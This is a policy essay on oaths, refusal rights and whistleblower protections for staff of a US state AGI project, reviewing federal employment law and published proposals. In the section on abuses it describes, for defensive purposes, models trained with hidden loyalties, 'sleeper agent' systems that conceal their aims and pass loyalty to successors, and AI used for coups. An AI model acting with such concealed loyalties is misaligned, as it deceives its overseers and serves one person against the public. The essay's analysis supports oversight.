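# Oaths, refusal rights and whistleblower channels for staff of state AGI projects

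## How the staff of a state AGI project can check its misuse

A state AGI project is a programme that a national government runs or controls to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Anyone directing such a project could use it for private or partisan ends. Its staff would be among the first to know about such misuse, and in some cases the only people able to object.

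Three legal devices affect what the project's staff can do. An oath of office is a promise that public servants swear when they take up a post, stating what they owe allegiance to. A refusal right is a legal rule that bars employers from punishing workers for declining a task that would break the law. A whistleblower channel is a route for reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act. Such a report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the worker for making it. Governments already use versions of all three for soldiers, civil servants and intelligence officers.

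A state AGI project is one that a government controls, even if the government owns none of it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines a case in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control, which she notes it might do without nationalising a company. The Defense Production Act lets the executive direct the supply of materials and services and compel firms to accept defence contracts. If the government used the Act to take up most of the available computing power, it could in effect end frontier training everywhere else, though she adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible.

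Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something similar in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He describes a joint venture of AI labs, cloud companies and government, modeled on the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Harris and Harris (2025), of the firm Gladstone AI, concluded from more than 100 interviews for *America's Superintelligence Project* that the Department of Energy would most likely own the project. Most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run the work day to day, so Harris and Harris also expect a public-private partnership. Under any of these designs, officials would work beside contractors and company employees, so a charter that covered only civil servants would leave out many of the people who matter.

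### How close governments are to such a project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. By mid-November 2026, the US government had not publicly announced such a program, but it had three looser arrangements with the companies that build the most capable systems.

The Genesis Mission is the federal programme for applying AI to scientific research. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) says several leading developers are committing $2.4 billion worth of computing power to it. Of the three arrangements, this is the closest in form to a state project, because private computing power goes to a purpose the government sets. But that purpose is science, and the companies still build and own the models.

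At the end of September 2026, the companies agreed in the White House accord to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Trump described the accord as "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). Its standards are voluntary, so they give the state no control over the companies' work.

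On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, so the report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reported that it will not function as an AI research laboratory. One of its leaders is the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, but none of the reported tasks concerns the staff of a future government project.

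In an executive order of 29 September, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and asked for a proposed federal definition of the new term, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reported. A charter that uses the new term before it has been defined leaves its scope undefined.

The government is a privileged customer. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president Maduro and for targeting in the fighting with Iran. It also describes an executive order that gives parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Full state control is still only something outsiders call for. Ackerman's *We Need to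 Nationalize the AI Companies* argued for it on 30 October 2026.

There is less public evidence for China. Harris and Harris cite a state investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, about $275 billion by their estimate after adjusting for purchasing power, and suggest it could be seen as a first move towards a nationally coordinated strategy. They infer this from the spending, and they are also arguing for an American project.

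Secrecy limits any such survey. Officials kept the Manhattan Project from Congress and even from the vice president, as Aschenbrenner notes in Situational Awareness. There is also a practical reason to draft staff provisions before a project exists. Forethought expects that a government would design such a project in response to a crisis, and in a crisis officials use whatever template already exists.

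### Why a leader needs the staff

A director who wants to misuse a project needs other people to change the access permissions, prepare the training data, run the job and keep quiet afterwards. Each of them can refuse or tell somebody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. It cites soldiers who refused to join coups, company whistleblowers who made misconduct harder to hide, and autocrats who could not act without the support of their armies. Forethought adds the South Korean commanders who refused orders in the constitutional crisis of December 2024.

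One of their examples, the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, shows both the strength and the weakness of the check. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and left office, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, the solicitor general, carried out the order. The two refusals did not prevent the dismissal, but they made it public and very damaging politically, and Nixon resigned the following August. In a secret project, the public might never learn of such refusals.

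An abuse also becomes riskier to attempt as the number of people it requires grows, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each person who knows of the abuse has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, whatever the others do. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 14 per cent for three people, 64 per cent for 20 and more than 99 per cent for 100. Assuming independence makes these figures too high, because a leader will choose loyal people for the task and colleagues take their cue from one another, but the risk still rises with the number of people needed.

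This is why Davidson and colleagues want military research with AI to involve enough people for whistleblowers to notice a coming coup reliably. But Harris and Harris accept that the group in control of a superintelligence project (one aiming at AI far beyond human ability) has to stay small to prevent leaks. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects a core team of a few hundred researchers who would live with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. If the group must be small, the law has to raise the likelihood that any one person acts. In the same calculation, raising that likelihood from 5 to 15 per cent increases the chance that at least one person in a group of 20 acts from 64 per cent to about 96 per cent.

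Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that many such leaders are opportunists, who would consider a takeover only if it looked easy. If that is right, ordinary obstacles prevent a good share of attempts, and staff who might refuse orders or disclose misuse are one such obstacle. Protections for those staff are worth less if most of the danger comes from people who plan for years and pick their staff accordingly. Nobody has data that would settle which is true for AI projects.

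The check also depends on the project having human staff. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person, and an employment charter would then do nothing to prevent misuse.

### The abuses that staff would see

The simplest abuse is private access to an unrestricted model. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a version without that training, often called a helpful-only model, will assist with anything. Davidson and colleagues expect that chief executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems, citing security or productivity. They describe a leader who has no thought of a coup until such a model suggests seizing power as the best way to achieve his aims, then supplies a plan with plausible deniability. Harris and Harris worry about a single person at a console launching crippling cyberattacks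 or automated persuasion campaigns without anyone else approving or even knowing. The likely witnesses are ordinary staff, such as the administrator who grants the permission or the engineer who is asked to switch off the usage log.

Governments used intelligence agencies against domestic opponents long before AI. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, exposed how US intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights and anti-war groups. Congress later passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in response, which Forethought cites as an example of a scandal making legislation possible. Those spying programmes needed many staff, because agents had to open the letters and keep the files. Automated data processing removes much of that labour, and Forethought fears the prosecution of political enemies on an unprecedented scale. Inside an AGI project, the people who adapt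 a model for a police or intelligence agency would be well placed to notice what it was for.

Secretly changing a model's loyalties is the abuse most specific to AI. The altered model appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, although today's deception is basic and easy to detect. In the scenario they describe, a compromised system helps build its successor and passes on its loyalty, and the military eventually uses a system that has inherited it.

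Outsiders would struggle to find a hidden loyalty in a model. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, teams with access to a model's training data identified its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Staff who handle the data and the training code are therefore the best witnesses. Davidson and colleagues propose that separate teams write the model's rules, produce the training data and run the training, and that several people review all code. These security measures also increase the number of people a conspirator has to recruit.

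Davidson and colleagues point out that some steps towards a coup, such as inserting secret loyalties, may break no law. A refusal right that covers only unlawful tasks would not help an engineer ordered to insert them. The charter, or the statute behind it, has to ban the act by name for the staff protections to apply.

### Oath, refusal right and channel

A director might tell an engineer to add undocumented training data so that the next model will put the director's instructions above the law, even though the project's charter forbids this.

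An oath affects a staff member's judgement before she acts. If she has sworn allegiance to the constitution, she has a public reason to think that loyalty to her director has limits, and she knows that her colleagues swore the same oath. But the oath does not protect her job or inform anyone of misuse, and a director who is confident that she will stay silent can wait for her to resign.

A refusal right lets an engineer withhold her work and keep her post. The director then loses time and her skill, which may be a serious loss if only a handful of people can do the task. But her refusal may also make almost no difference, because the director can give the job to another engineer without anyone outside the team hearing of it. Nixon also looked for a replacement when Justice Department officials refused his order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor, and the third official he turned to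 carried it out.

A whistleblower channel carries a report of abuse to someone who can halt the work, discipline the director or alert Congress. Of the three tools, only a channel can stop an abuse when every other member of the team is willing to take part. But the recipient may be slow, may lack the clearance to hear the report, or may answer to the person accused. While she waits for a response, an engineer who has a channel but no refusal right must choose between doing the forbidden work and facing dismissal for disobedience.

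Each tool therefore makes up for weaknesses in the others, and anyone reviewing a draft that contains only one should ask about the other two. Each also has a drawback. The project will attract spies, and a saboteur could abuse a rule that lets one person hold up work or carry secrets to an outsider. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that even junior staff should be able to pause a training run. She accepts some risk of sabotage and limits it by requiring senior approval for longer pauses. A refusal right carries less of that risk than a power to pause, because the project keeps running without the person who refuses.

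### What the published plans contain

Six published proposals address how a US government project should work or what should restrain it. The table compares their provisions on oversight, reporting and dissent. The Commission's entry uses its recommendation as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse.

| Plan | Oath for staff | Refusal right | Channel or whistleblower protection | Related checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
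| US-China Commission, 2024 | None | None | None | None |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | None | None; trusts existing norms | None | Senate confirmation of key officials |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | None | None | Whistleblower protection and a duty to report | Overseers talk directly to researchers |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2025 | None | None | Secure channels and protection from retaliation, as a failsafe | Oversight by several government bodies |
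| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | None | Raised as a principle to consider; no rule drafted | Dissent channel and whistleblower protection | Junior staff may pause training |
| Forethought, 2026 | None | None | Reform so that national-security whistleblowers can talk to Congress | Call for a template that distributes power |

All four plans from 2025 and 2026 include a channel or protection for people who report misuse. Only Hastings-Woodhouse discusses refusal, looking at industrial rules that let workers stop hazardous work and suggesting further research on how those rules would apply to AGI.

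The main argument for adding no new safeguards comes from Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness. He holds that the courts, the constitution and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders have restrained the government's power for hundreds of years, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. The comparison with the labs is fair, but generals refuse illegal orders as sworn officers, with training and a body of military law behind them. A machine-learning researcher who joins from a company as a contractor has none of these unless someone provides them. The norm of refusing illegal orders would therefore have to be built for most of the project's workforce.

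The duty to report is the most demanding idea in the table. Harris and Harris propose it because of what people in the labs and in government told them. They write that some labs use their policy teams to filter what officials hear, and that many researchers want to share concerns with the government but are not allowed to. They recommend that a project's overseers talk to technical staff directly and constantly, and that the project adopt explicit whistleblower protections and a duty to report.

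Whistleblower protection lets employees decide that speaking up is not worth the trouble, while a duty to report makes silence a breach. The duty can be a relief for a hesitant engineer, who can tell her colleagues that she had no choice. It also means that a leader who plans to misuse the project needs everyone who knows of the plan to break a rule. But a broad duty can produce too many trivial reports for the recipient to handle, and someone who has kept quiet for a month may stay quiet for fear of being punished for the delay. Without strong protection, the duty would also force people to expose themselves to retaliation.

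Harris and Harris do not specify what staff must report, how soon, to whom, or what happens to those who fail to report. The most serious gap is the recipient. When discussing technical control, they propose protecting researchers who give project leadership an assessment that contradicts their managers. That helps when middle managers hide bad news, but it is useless when the leadership is the problem. Elsewhere they ask for trusted lines from researchers to national security decision-makers that bypass lab executives. This is closer to what a charter needs, although those decision-makers may be the people giving the orders. A workable duty to report has to name at least one recipient whom the project's director can neither appoint nor dismiss.

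None of the six best-known plans sets out an oath for project staff in these provisions, though someone may have proposed one elsewhere. The closest is Forethought's suggestion that researchers at AI companies form a coalition, make individual pledges about uses they will not support, and enforce them by boycott. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project helped to found in 1945. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in 2026 urging the industry to slow down, according to Townhall, which is some sign of interest in collective action. But they signed publicly and in large numbers, which the staff of a secret project could not do. Unlike an oath of office, a pledge among colleagues is not made to a public authority and names no object of allegiance.

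The same literature is far more exact about the loyalties of AI systems than about those of staff. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to follow the law, to refuse to help insert secret loyalties and, when used in government, to serve no partisan interest. Their list of rules includes no corresponding promise for the engineers who train these systems.

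## Settling who employs the staff and which laws protect them

In the United States, Congress has written separate whistleblowing rules for civil servants, intelligence staff, soldiers and contractors, so the rights of an engineer on a state AGI project depend mostly on who employs her. Whoever decides which institution the project legally belongs to therefore determines many of these rights before anyone drafts a clause on refusal or disclosure.

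In the earlier example, a director orders an engineer to train a hidden loyalty to him into the next model. She refuses and reports the order to the inspector general, an official inside a US agency who investigates its wrongdoing and reports to both the agency head and Congress. The director then moves her to a job away from the model. Assuming for now that his order violated a federal regulation, whether she has a case and who hears it still depend on who employs her.

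### One complaint, five employers

A staff member is best protected in a civilian department. The core of the Whistleblower Protection Act is section 2302 of Title 5 of the US Code. The Office of Personnel Management's *Policy Template*, a model policy issued to agencies in 2026, reproduces the section's list of forbidden personnel practices. A supervisor may not punish an employee for refusing an order that would require her to violate a law, rule or regulation, or for disclosing what she reasonably believes to be an abuse of authority, a breach of the law, serious waste or mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She is still protected if her report to an inspector general includes classified evidence, but not if she discloses that evidence to the press. If the project's director retaliates, the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates.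 She can then take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a quasi-judicial body that reviews personnel actions.

Even in a civilian department, some of the most useful witnesses, such as safety evaluators, have weaker protection because reporting problems is part of their job. They now face a harder test than other whistleblowers when they claim retaliation. Capitol Releases describes a bill from Senators Grassley and Wyden that would require them to prove only what other whistleblowers must, that their disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the agency's action.

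The engineer would have less protection at an intelligence agency. Section 2302 excludes by name the main members of the intelligence community, the group of US agencies, such as the CIA and NSA, that work under separate secrecy and employment rules. It also lets the President exclude any other agency or unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but only before the personnel action in dispute. He could therefore remove the engineer's protection before anyone on the project complained, but not after the director had moved her. A project that builds general-purpose AI would not obviously meet the "principal function" test, but a unit inside it that adapts models for espionage might.

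Section 3234 of Title 50 then applies to both intelligence staff and contractors' employees. It forbids reprisals for disclosures to listed recipients, including inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, but has no clause on refusing an unlawful order. It leaves enforcement to the President and gives the engineer no right to sue. Her agency's inspector general would look into the case, and she could ask for an external panel of inspectors general, which can only recommend a remedy to the agency head.

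If she serves in uniform, section 1034 of Title 10 protects her reports to an inspector general, a member of Congress or her chain of command. An inspector general investigates, and a board for the correction of military records can fix her service record. If she refuses an order, military criminal law applies. Courts presume that the order is lawful, and she may have to argue otherwise at her court-martial. A civilian engineer working beside her for the same service would normally have the full protection of section 2302 of Title 5.

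The national laboratories matter because Harris and Harris expect the Department of Energy to own the project. Contractors run nearly all of these laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, so most of their scientists are not federal employees. The department's contractor rules, Part 708 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, protect workers who report substantial violations of law, danger or abuse of authority. They also protect a worker who refuses a task that would violate a federal health or safety law, or that gives her a reasonable fear of serious injury to herself, her colleagues or the public. An order to plant a hidden loyalty in the model may meet neither condition, since any injury would depend on what the director later did with it. The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals hears these cases.

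Private AI companies already work for the government under contract. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers in 2025, and agreements with eight companies in May 2026. Section 4712 of Title 41 protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees who report wrongdoing connected with the contract or a substantial and specific danger. A parallel provision in Title 10 covers employees of Pentagon contractors. The agency's inspector general investigates complaints, the agency head decides, and an employee who gets no relief can go to federal court. Section 4712 does not protect refusal, but some state laws do. California's general whistleblower statute, for example, protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

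Section 4712 does not cover a contractor's employee whose disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or who learned of the problem while working for one. This exception can apply at the laboratories too, because the Department of Energy's intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community. An engineer could lose her access to federal court because the sponsor of her work changed from a civilian office to the NSA, even if her desk, salary and manager stayed the same. She would then have to rely on section 3234.

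Section 4712 generally bars the company from punishing her even if a federal official requests it, but not if the official issues a binding directive within his authority. The director of a state AGI project might well have that authority. The Senate has taken up a bill, S. 874, to protect whistleblowers, including contractors, "when a Federal employee orders a reprisal", according to the Congressional Record.

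The table gives the results for her refusal and her report. The entries for intelligence, the military, the laboratories and contractors follow the settled text of those provisions. Congress amends them often, so a drafter should check the current code.

| Employer | Main rule | Does the law protect her refusal? | Does it protect her report? | Who hears her case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian department | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Yes, if the order would break the law | Yes | Office of Special Counsel, then Merit Systems Protection Board |
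| Intelligence agency | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | No express rule | Yes, to listed recipients | Agency inspector general, then possibly an external panel |
| Armed forces | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Only as a defence at court-martial | Yes | Inspector general and a records board |
| National laboratory run by a contractor | 10 CFR 708; 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Only on health and safety grounds | Yes, with limits for intelligence work | Energy Department's hearings office, or the section 4712 route |
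| AI company under a civilian contract | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | No federal rule; some states protect it | Yes, except for intelligence work | Inspector general and agency head, then federal court |

All five employers leave her some protected way to report. They differ most on refusal, and only the civilian department protects refusal of any unlawful order.

### Staff whom the President can reclassify

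That advantage lasts only while her post stays in an ordinary category. Section 2302 does not cover posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts of this kind. WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) reports that on 3 June President Trump moved an estimated 8,000 posts into it and made their holders at-will employees, whom the government can dismiss without giving a reason.

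The change removes section 2302 and the usual notice and appeal before dismissal. In place of section 2302, each agency must write an internal policy with the same prohibitions. The engineer formally keeps her right to refuse an unlawful order, because OPM copied that clause into its template, but she can no longer take her case to the Office of Special Counsel. Under the template, she has 15 business days to complain to her own agency's general counsel, whose office investigates and decides within 60 days. The agency head may reopen the decision on his own initiative, and nobody outside the agency reviews it.

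An employee's complaint goes to a lawyer who works for the agency head, and the agency head, who may support the project's director, can overturn a ruling in the employee's favour. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that without independent enforcement the protections will be "merely symbolic". That seems right for a project where the likely wrongdoer is at or near the top.

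The administration defends the rule as a matter of democratic accountability. The final rule, OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, lists among its purposes the quick removal of staff who obstruct the democratic process by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives". OPM director Scott Kupor says that there will be no loyalty tests and that the change does not interfere with whistleblower protections (FedScoop, *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*). He objects to people who refuse the administration's lawful orders (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026). An elected government does need staff who carry out its lawful decisions, but the engineer's dispute is over whether the order was lawful, and under the new system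 the agency that gave the order also decides that.

Schedule Policy/Career probably does not cover an AGI project's junior engineers for now. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* cites an official who puts 97 per cent of the transferred posts at GS-15, the top grade of the general civil service pay scale, or higher. However, the posts include programme managers and people who set cybersecurity policy, and FedScoop found chief information officers and several roles that involve AI on the list. The project's head of evaluations or security could also be covered.

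The category could also grow. OPM first estimated that it would cover 50,000 posts. Officials told MeriTalk that they had no plans to add more, but WXXI News reports that the administration has not ruled it out. The Congressional Research Service notes that the final rule does not define the key phrase, and that the administration reads it to include work with non-public policy proposals. On that reading, someone who writes the rules for how a government model should behave might count as a policy-maker.

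Unions and advocacy groups are challenging the scheme in court. It is unclear how far judges can review a placement under the ordinary law on agency decisions, because the President places posts in the schedule. Congress could settle the matter by defining the phrase or by forbidding the President to remove protections through reclassification. A statutory charter could do the same for the project alone by declaring that only Senate-confirmed posts can fall within the policy-making exclusion of section 2302.

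### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

So far the example has assumed that the director's order violated a regulation. If it broke no law, as may well be true of secret loyalties, section 2302 would not protect the engineer's refusal, because that protection covers only illegal orders. Her report could still rest on abuse of authority, which fits a director who uses a public system for his own benefit, or on a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

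Under American whistleblower law, a disclosure satisfies that phrase if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably conclude that the government's actions show such a danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. Courts have not required a looming catastrophe, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for the pending AI bills. But *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) concedes that the same phrase in one of those bills will probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harm. An engineer with test results showing that a model can cripple a power grid has a strong claim to protection, but one who has only a trend line to support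 a fear that the next model will be uncontrollable does not.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes bringing a centralised project's internal dissent channels under the Whistleblower Protection Act and widening the danger standard for contractors to cover a reasonable belief that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. The first change would help only staff whom the Act covers, so it too depends on where the project is housed. The second would help the engineer with the trend line. The test would become whether speaking would make a danger less likely, rather than whether the danger exists, with no minimum for either the danger or the reduction. Almost any sincere safety worry would pass. That is tolerable if the disclosure goes to a cleared official who can assess it, but much less so if the same test protects a leak of model designs.

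The existing phrase has another gap, which matters more for misuse by leaders. A plot to keep a president in office illegally is not obviously a danger to "public health or safety". Adding national security helps, but a director may claim that his own secrecy serves it. A charter would do better to name threats to constitutional government as a separate ground for disclosure.

### Bills and laws written for AI companies

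Staff at private AI companies have mostly had to rely on laws written for other purposes. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) explains that aviation, nuclear power and mining have their own federal whistleblower statutes, but AI has none. It counts 44 states that bar dismissals contrary to public policy, though courts there have wanted the employee to identify a specific statutory violation. In July 2024 OpenAI employees resorted to securities law to complain that the company's agreements stopped people from reporting to the government.

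The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI-related breach of federal law or a security weakness that could let outsiders steal the technology. It would also cover reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Staff could report inside the company, to a regulator or law enforcement, or to any member of Congress.

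In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but list faults that a project drafter should not copy. Under the words "failure to appropriately respond", an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill does not protect someone who refuses an unlawful instruction, nor does it cover evaluators whose employer tests a model for the developer. The engineer's case shows another omission. The bill has no ground for abuse of authority, so she would have to present the hidden loyalty as a danger to safety or national security.

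In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this version stronger because it covers contractors as well as employees and gives them meaningful remedies. The amendment had not become law by early November. In late September Grassley tried to pass the separate Act by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, and the final text will show whether the amendment survived. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions, which Sayidali and colleagues praise more cautiously.

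California's SB 53, already in force, protects safety disclosures only where the risk reaches a catastrophic threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who prepares training data might not qualify.

How much of this protection would survive a government takeover depends on the form the takeover takes. In the first case, the company keeps its staff and works under a federal contract. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress had passed it, would presumably still apply to the company, as would the defence bill amendment, and section 4712 would also be available. SB 53 would lose some of its reach because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The company could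 argue that this exclusion applies when its engineers report on a model built to federal order.

If the staff become federal employees instead, the protections designed for AI companies probably won't cover them. Nobody can claim money from the federal government unless Congress has clearly allowed it, and the sponsors wrote the Act for private employers. The engineer could still bring a claim against her old company for earlier retaliation, since the Act covers former employees and generally allows six years to do so. The defence bill amendment copies most of the Act and would face the same difficulty. The Great American AI Act would too, unless its final text expressly names federal agencies as employers. SB 53 would almost entirely cease to apply, because a state cannot regulate the federal government as an employer without its consent.

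Whether the transfer leaves her worse off depends on where she is posted. In an ordinary civilian post she would gain the federal protection for refusal, and she could report a danger or an abuse of authority without showing that her employer had failed to respond. In an intelligence agency she would lose California's protection for refusal and get no federal equivalent. The same presidential order could send one member of a team to an ordinary civilian post and another to an intelligence agency.

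### Choosing a home or writing one rule

A drafter who wants results quickly should start with the choice of which agency will house the project. The President can place it in a civilian department without new legislation if he has the money and authority to run it, and section 2302 then applies from the first day to civil servants in ordinary posts. An intelligence agency is the worst choice for this purpose. It may have better physical security, but a civilian department can borrow secure buildings and vetting procedures without putting everyone under the intelligence employment rules.

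Placing the project in an agency with strong staff protections is still not enough. The President can remove some of those protections by designating a unit as an intelligence body or by reclassifying its senior posts. Such changes can happen fast. Trump created the forerunner of Schedule Policy/Career by executive order in 2020, Biden revoked it in 2021, and OPM added safeguards by regulation in 2024 and rescinded them in 2026. Also, much of the workforce would never be civil servants. In the partnership that Harris and Harris expect, a federal official, a laboratory scientist and a company engineer might see the same suspicious training run and have different rights to refuse to work on it.

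One rule for everyone would fix this. The hardest part would be defining whom it covers. Gitau and colleagues would extend the AI bill to any person with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and a project could use the same test, adding government staff and soldiers on its access list. Defining coverage by access is safer than listing employers. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected staff who reported fraud at publicly traded companies, but officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. An AGI project would have subcontractors, seconded researchers and outside testers from the start. Some companies might contribute computing power under a memorandum of understanding, which may not count as a contract or grant.

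The rule would also have to state that it applies despite the intelligence exclusions in sections 2302 and 4712 and any later reclassification. It should protect refusal and disclosure for the whole workforce and send every case to a single body whose members are cleared to see the evidence and independent of the project's director. It should also set a minimum and leave stronger existing protections in place. If Congress instead extended the intelligence rules to everyone for uniformity, civil servants would lose their current right to refuse unlawful orders.

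The intelligence agencies would resist an outside body that could examine their secrets, and commanders would worry about soldiers treating every disputed order as an employment matter. Congress could address the commanders' concern by limiting the refusal clause for uniformed staff to a short list of acts, such as inserting secret loyalties. The larger obstacle is passing any statute at all. Bullock and Arnold thought the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. It had sponsors from both parties and little opposition from industry, but it was still pending almost eighteen months after its introduction. A bill that also overrode the intelligence exclusions would be harder to pass.

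In practice the drafter needs both a civilian department to house the project at the start and a uniform statute as soon as Congress will pass one. Until then, contracts can provide some protection. The department can require every company on the project to promise not to punish a refusal or a report, and to impose the same promise on its subcontractors. This clause takes effect when the contract is signed, but the department would usually enforce it, and the department may have given the unlawful order. The contract should therefore let employees enforce the promise themselves, before an arbitrator or court that the department does not control.

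## Writing and administering an oath to the constitution

Laws and contracts protect an engineer only after she has refused an order or reported it, so the charter also needs an oath to guide her decision. The drafter can copy from several existing texts and should avoid at least one.

### Six oaths compared

Article VI of the US Constitution requires legislators and all executive and judicial officers to swear or affirm that they will support it. It prescribes no wording, as Federal News Network's *I do solemnly swear* (2021) notes. The first Congress wrote a one-sentence oath in 1789. During the Civil War, Congress added language to keep out Confederate sympathisers, and some of it survives in Title 5, section 3331 of the U.S. Code, *Oath of office* (2024). Civil servants and commissioned officers swear the same words, which the U.S. Army's *Oath of Commissioned Officers* reproduces.

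An official who takes this oath promises to defend the Constitution against "all enemies, foreign and domestic", which could include her own superior. Her promise of "true faith and allegiance" is to the Constitution, so neither the president nor her director has a separate claim on her allegiance. She swears without "mental reservation", so she cannot later claim that she had privately made an exception for her director's orders. She also promises to discharge the duties of her office "well and faithfully". A director could cite that clause against her, because following instructions is ordinarily one of those duties. The better reading is that no federal office includes a duty to break the Constitution, but the oath does not say so explicitly, and she has to infer it.

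Enlisted personnel take a different oath, under section 502 of Title 10. They make the same promise to the Constitution and then promise to obey the President and their officers, "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice". That code requires obedience only to lawful orders, but a new recruit would have to know the code to see the limit. In the first military oath, in 1789, enlisted men promised to support the Constitution, but Congress soon dropped that promise and restored it only in 1962.

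| Oath | Allegiance to | Promise of obedience | If a leader defies the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil servants and officers | The Constitution | None beyond the duties of the office | Side with the Constitution |
| US enlisted personnel | The Constitution | To the President and officers, within military law | Side with the Constitution and obey only lawful orders |
| German army, August 1934 | Adolf Hitler | Unconditional | Obey the leader |
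| German army today | The Federal Republic | None | Side with the state over any person |
| British Army | The monarch | To the monarch and superior officers | Unclear, because ministers act in the monarch's name |
| Chinese army | The Communist Party, the people and the country | To the Party's leadership and to orders | Obey the Party |

German soldiers of the Weimar Republic swore loyalty to its constitution. On 2 August 1934, within hours of President Hindenburg's death, the army's leaders had the troops swear "unconditional obedience" to Hitler by name. The cabinet did not pass a law covering the new text until 20 August. After the war, many officers said this oath had kept them out of the resistance. Some were surely making excuses, and Claus von Stauffenberg, who tried to kill Hitler in 1944, was bound by the same oath. The army's leaders changed what the troops swore loyalty to in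 a day and on their own authority, so one lesson for drafters is to put a project's oath in a statute that the director cannot amend. That would not have stopped Hitler, whose cabinet could already legislate alone, but it would obstruct a director without such power.

West Germany removed both Hitler's name and the promise of obedience from the military oath. Its career soldiers swear to serve the Federal Republic loyally and to defend the right and freedom of the German people. The law deals with orders separately. Federal civil servants swear to uphold the constitution.

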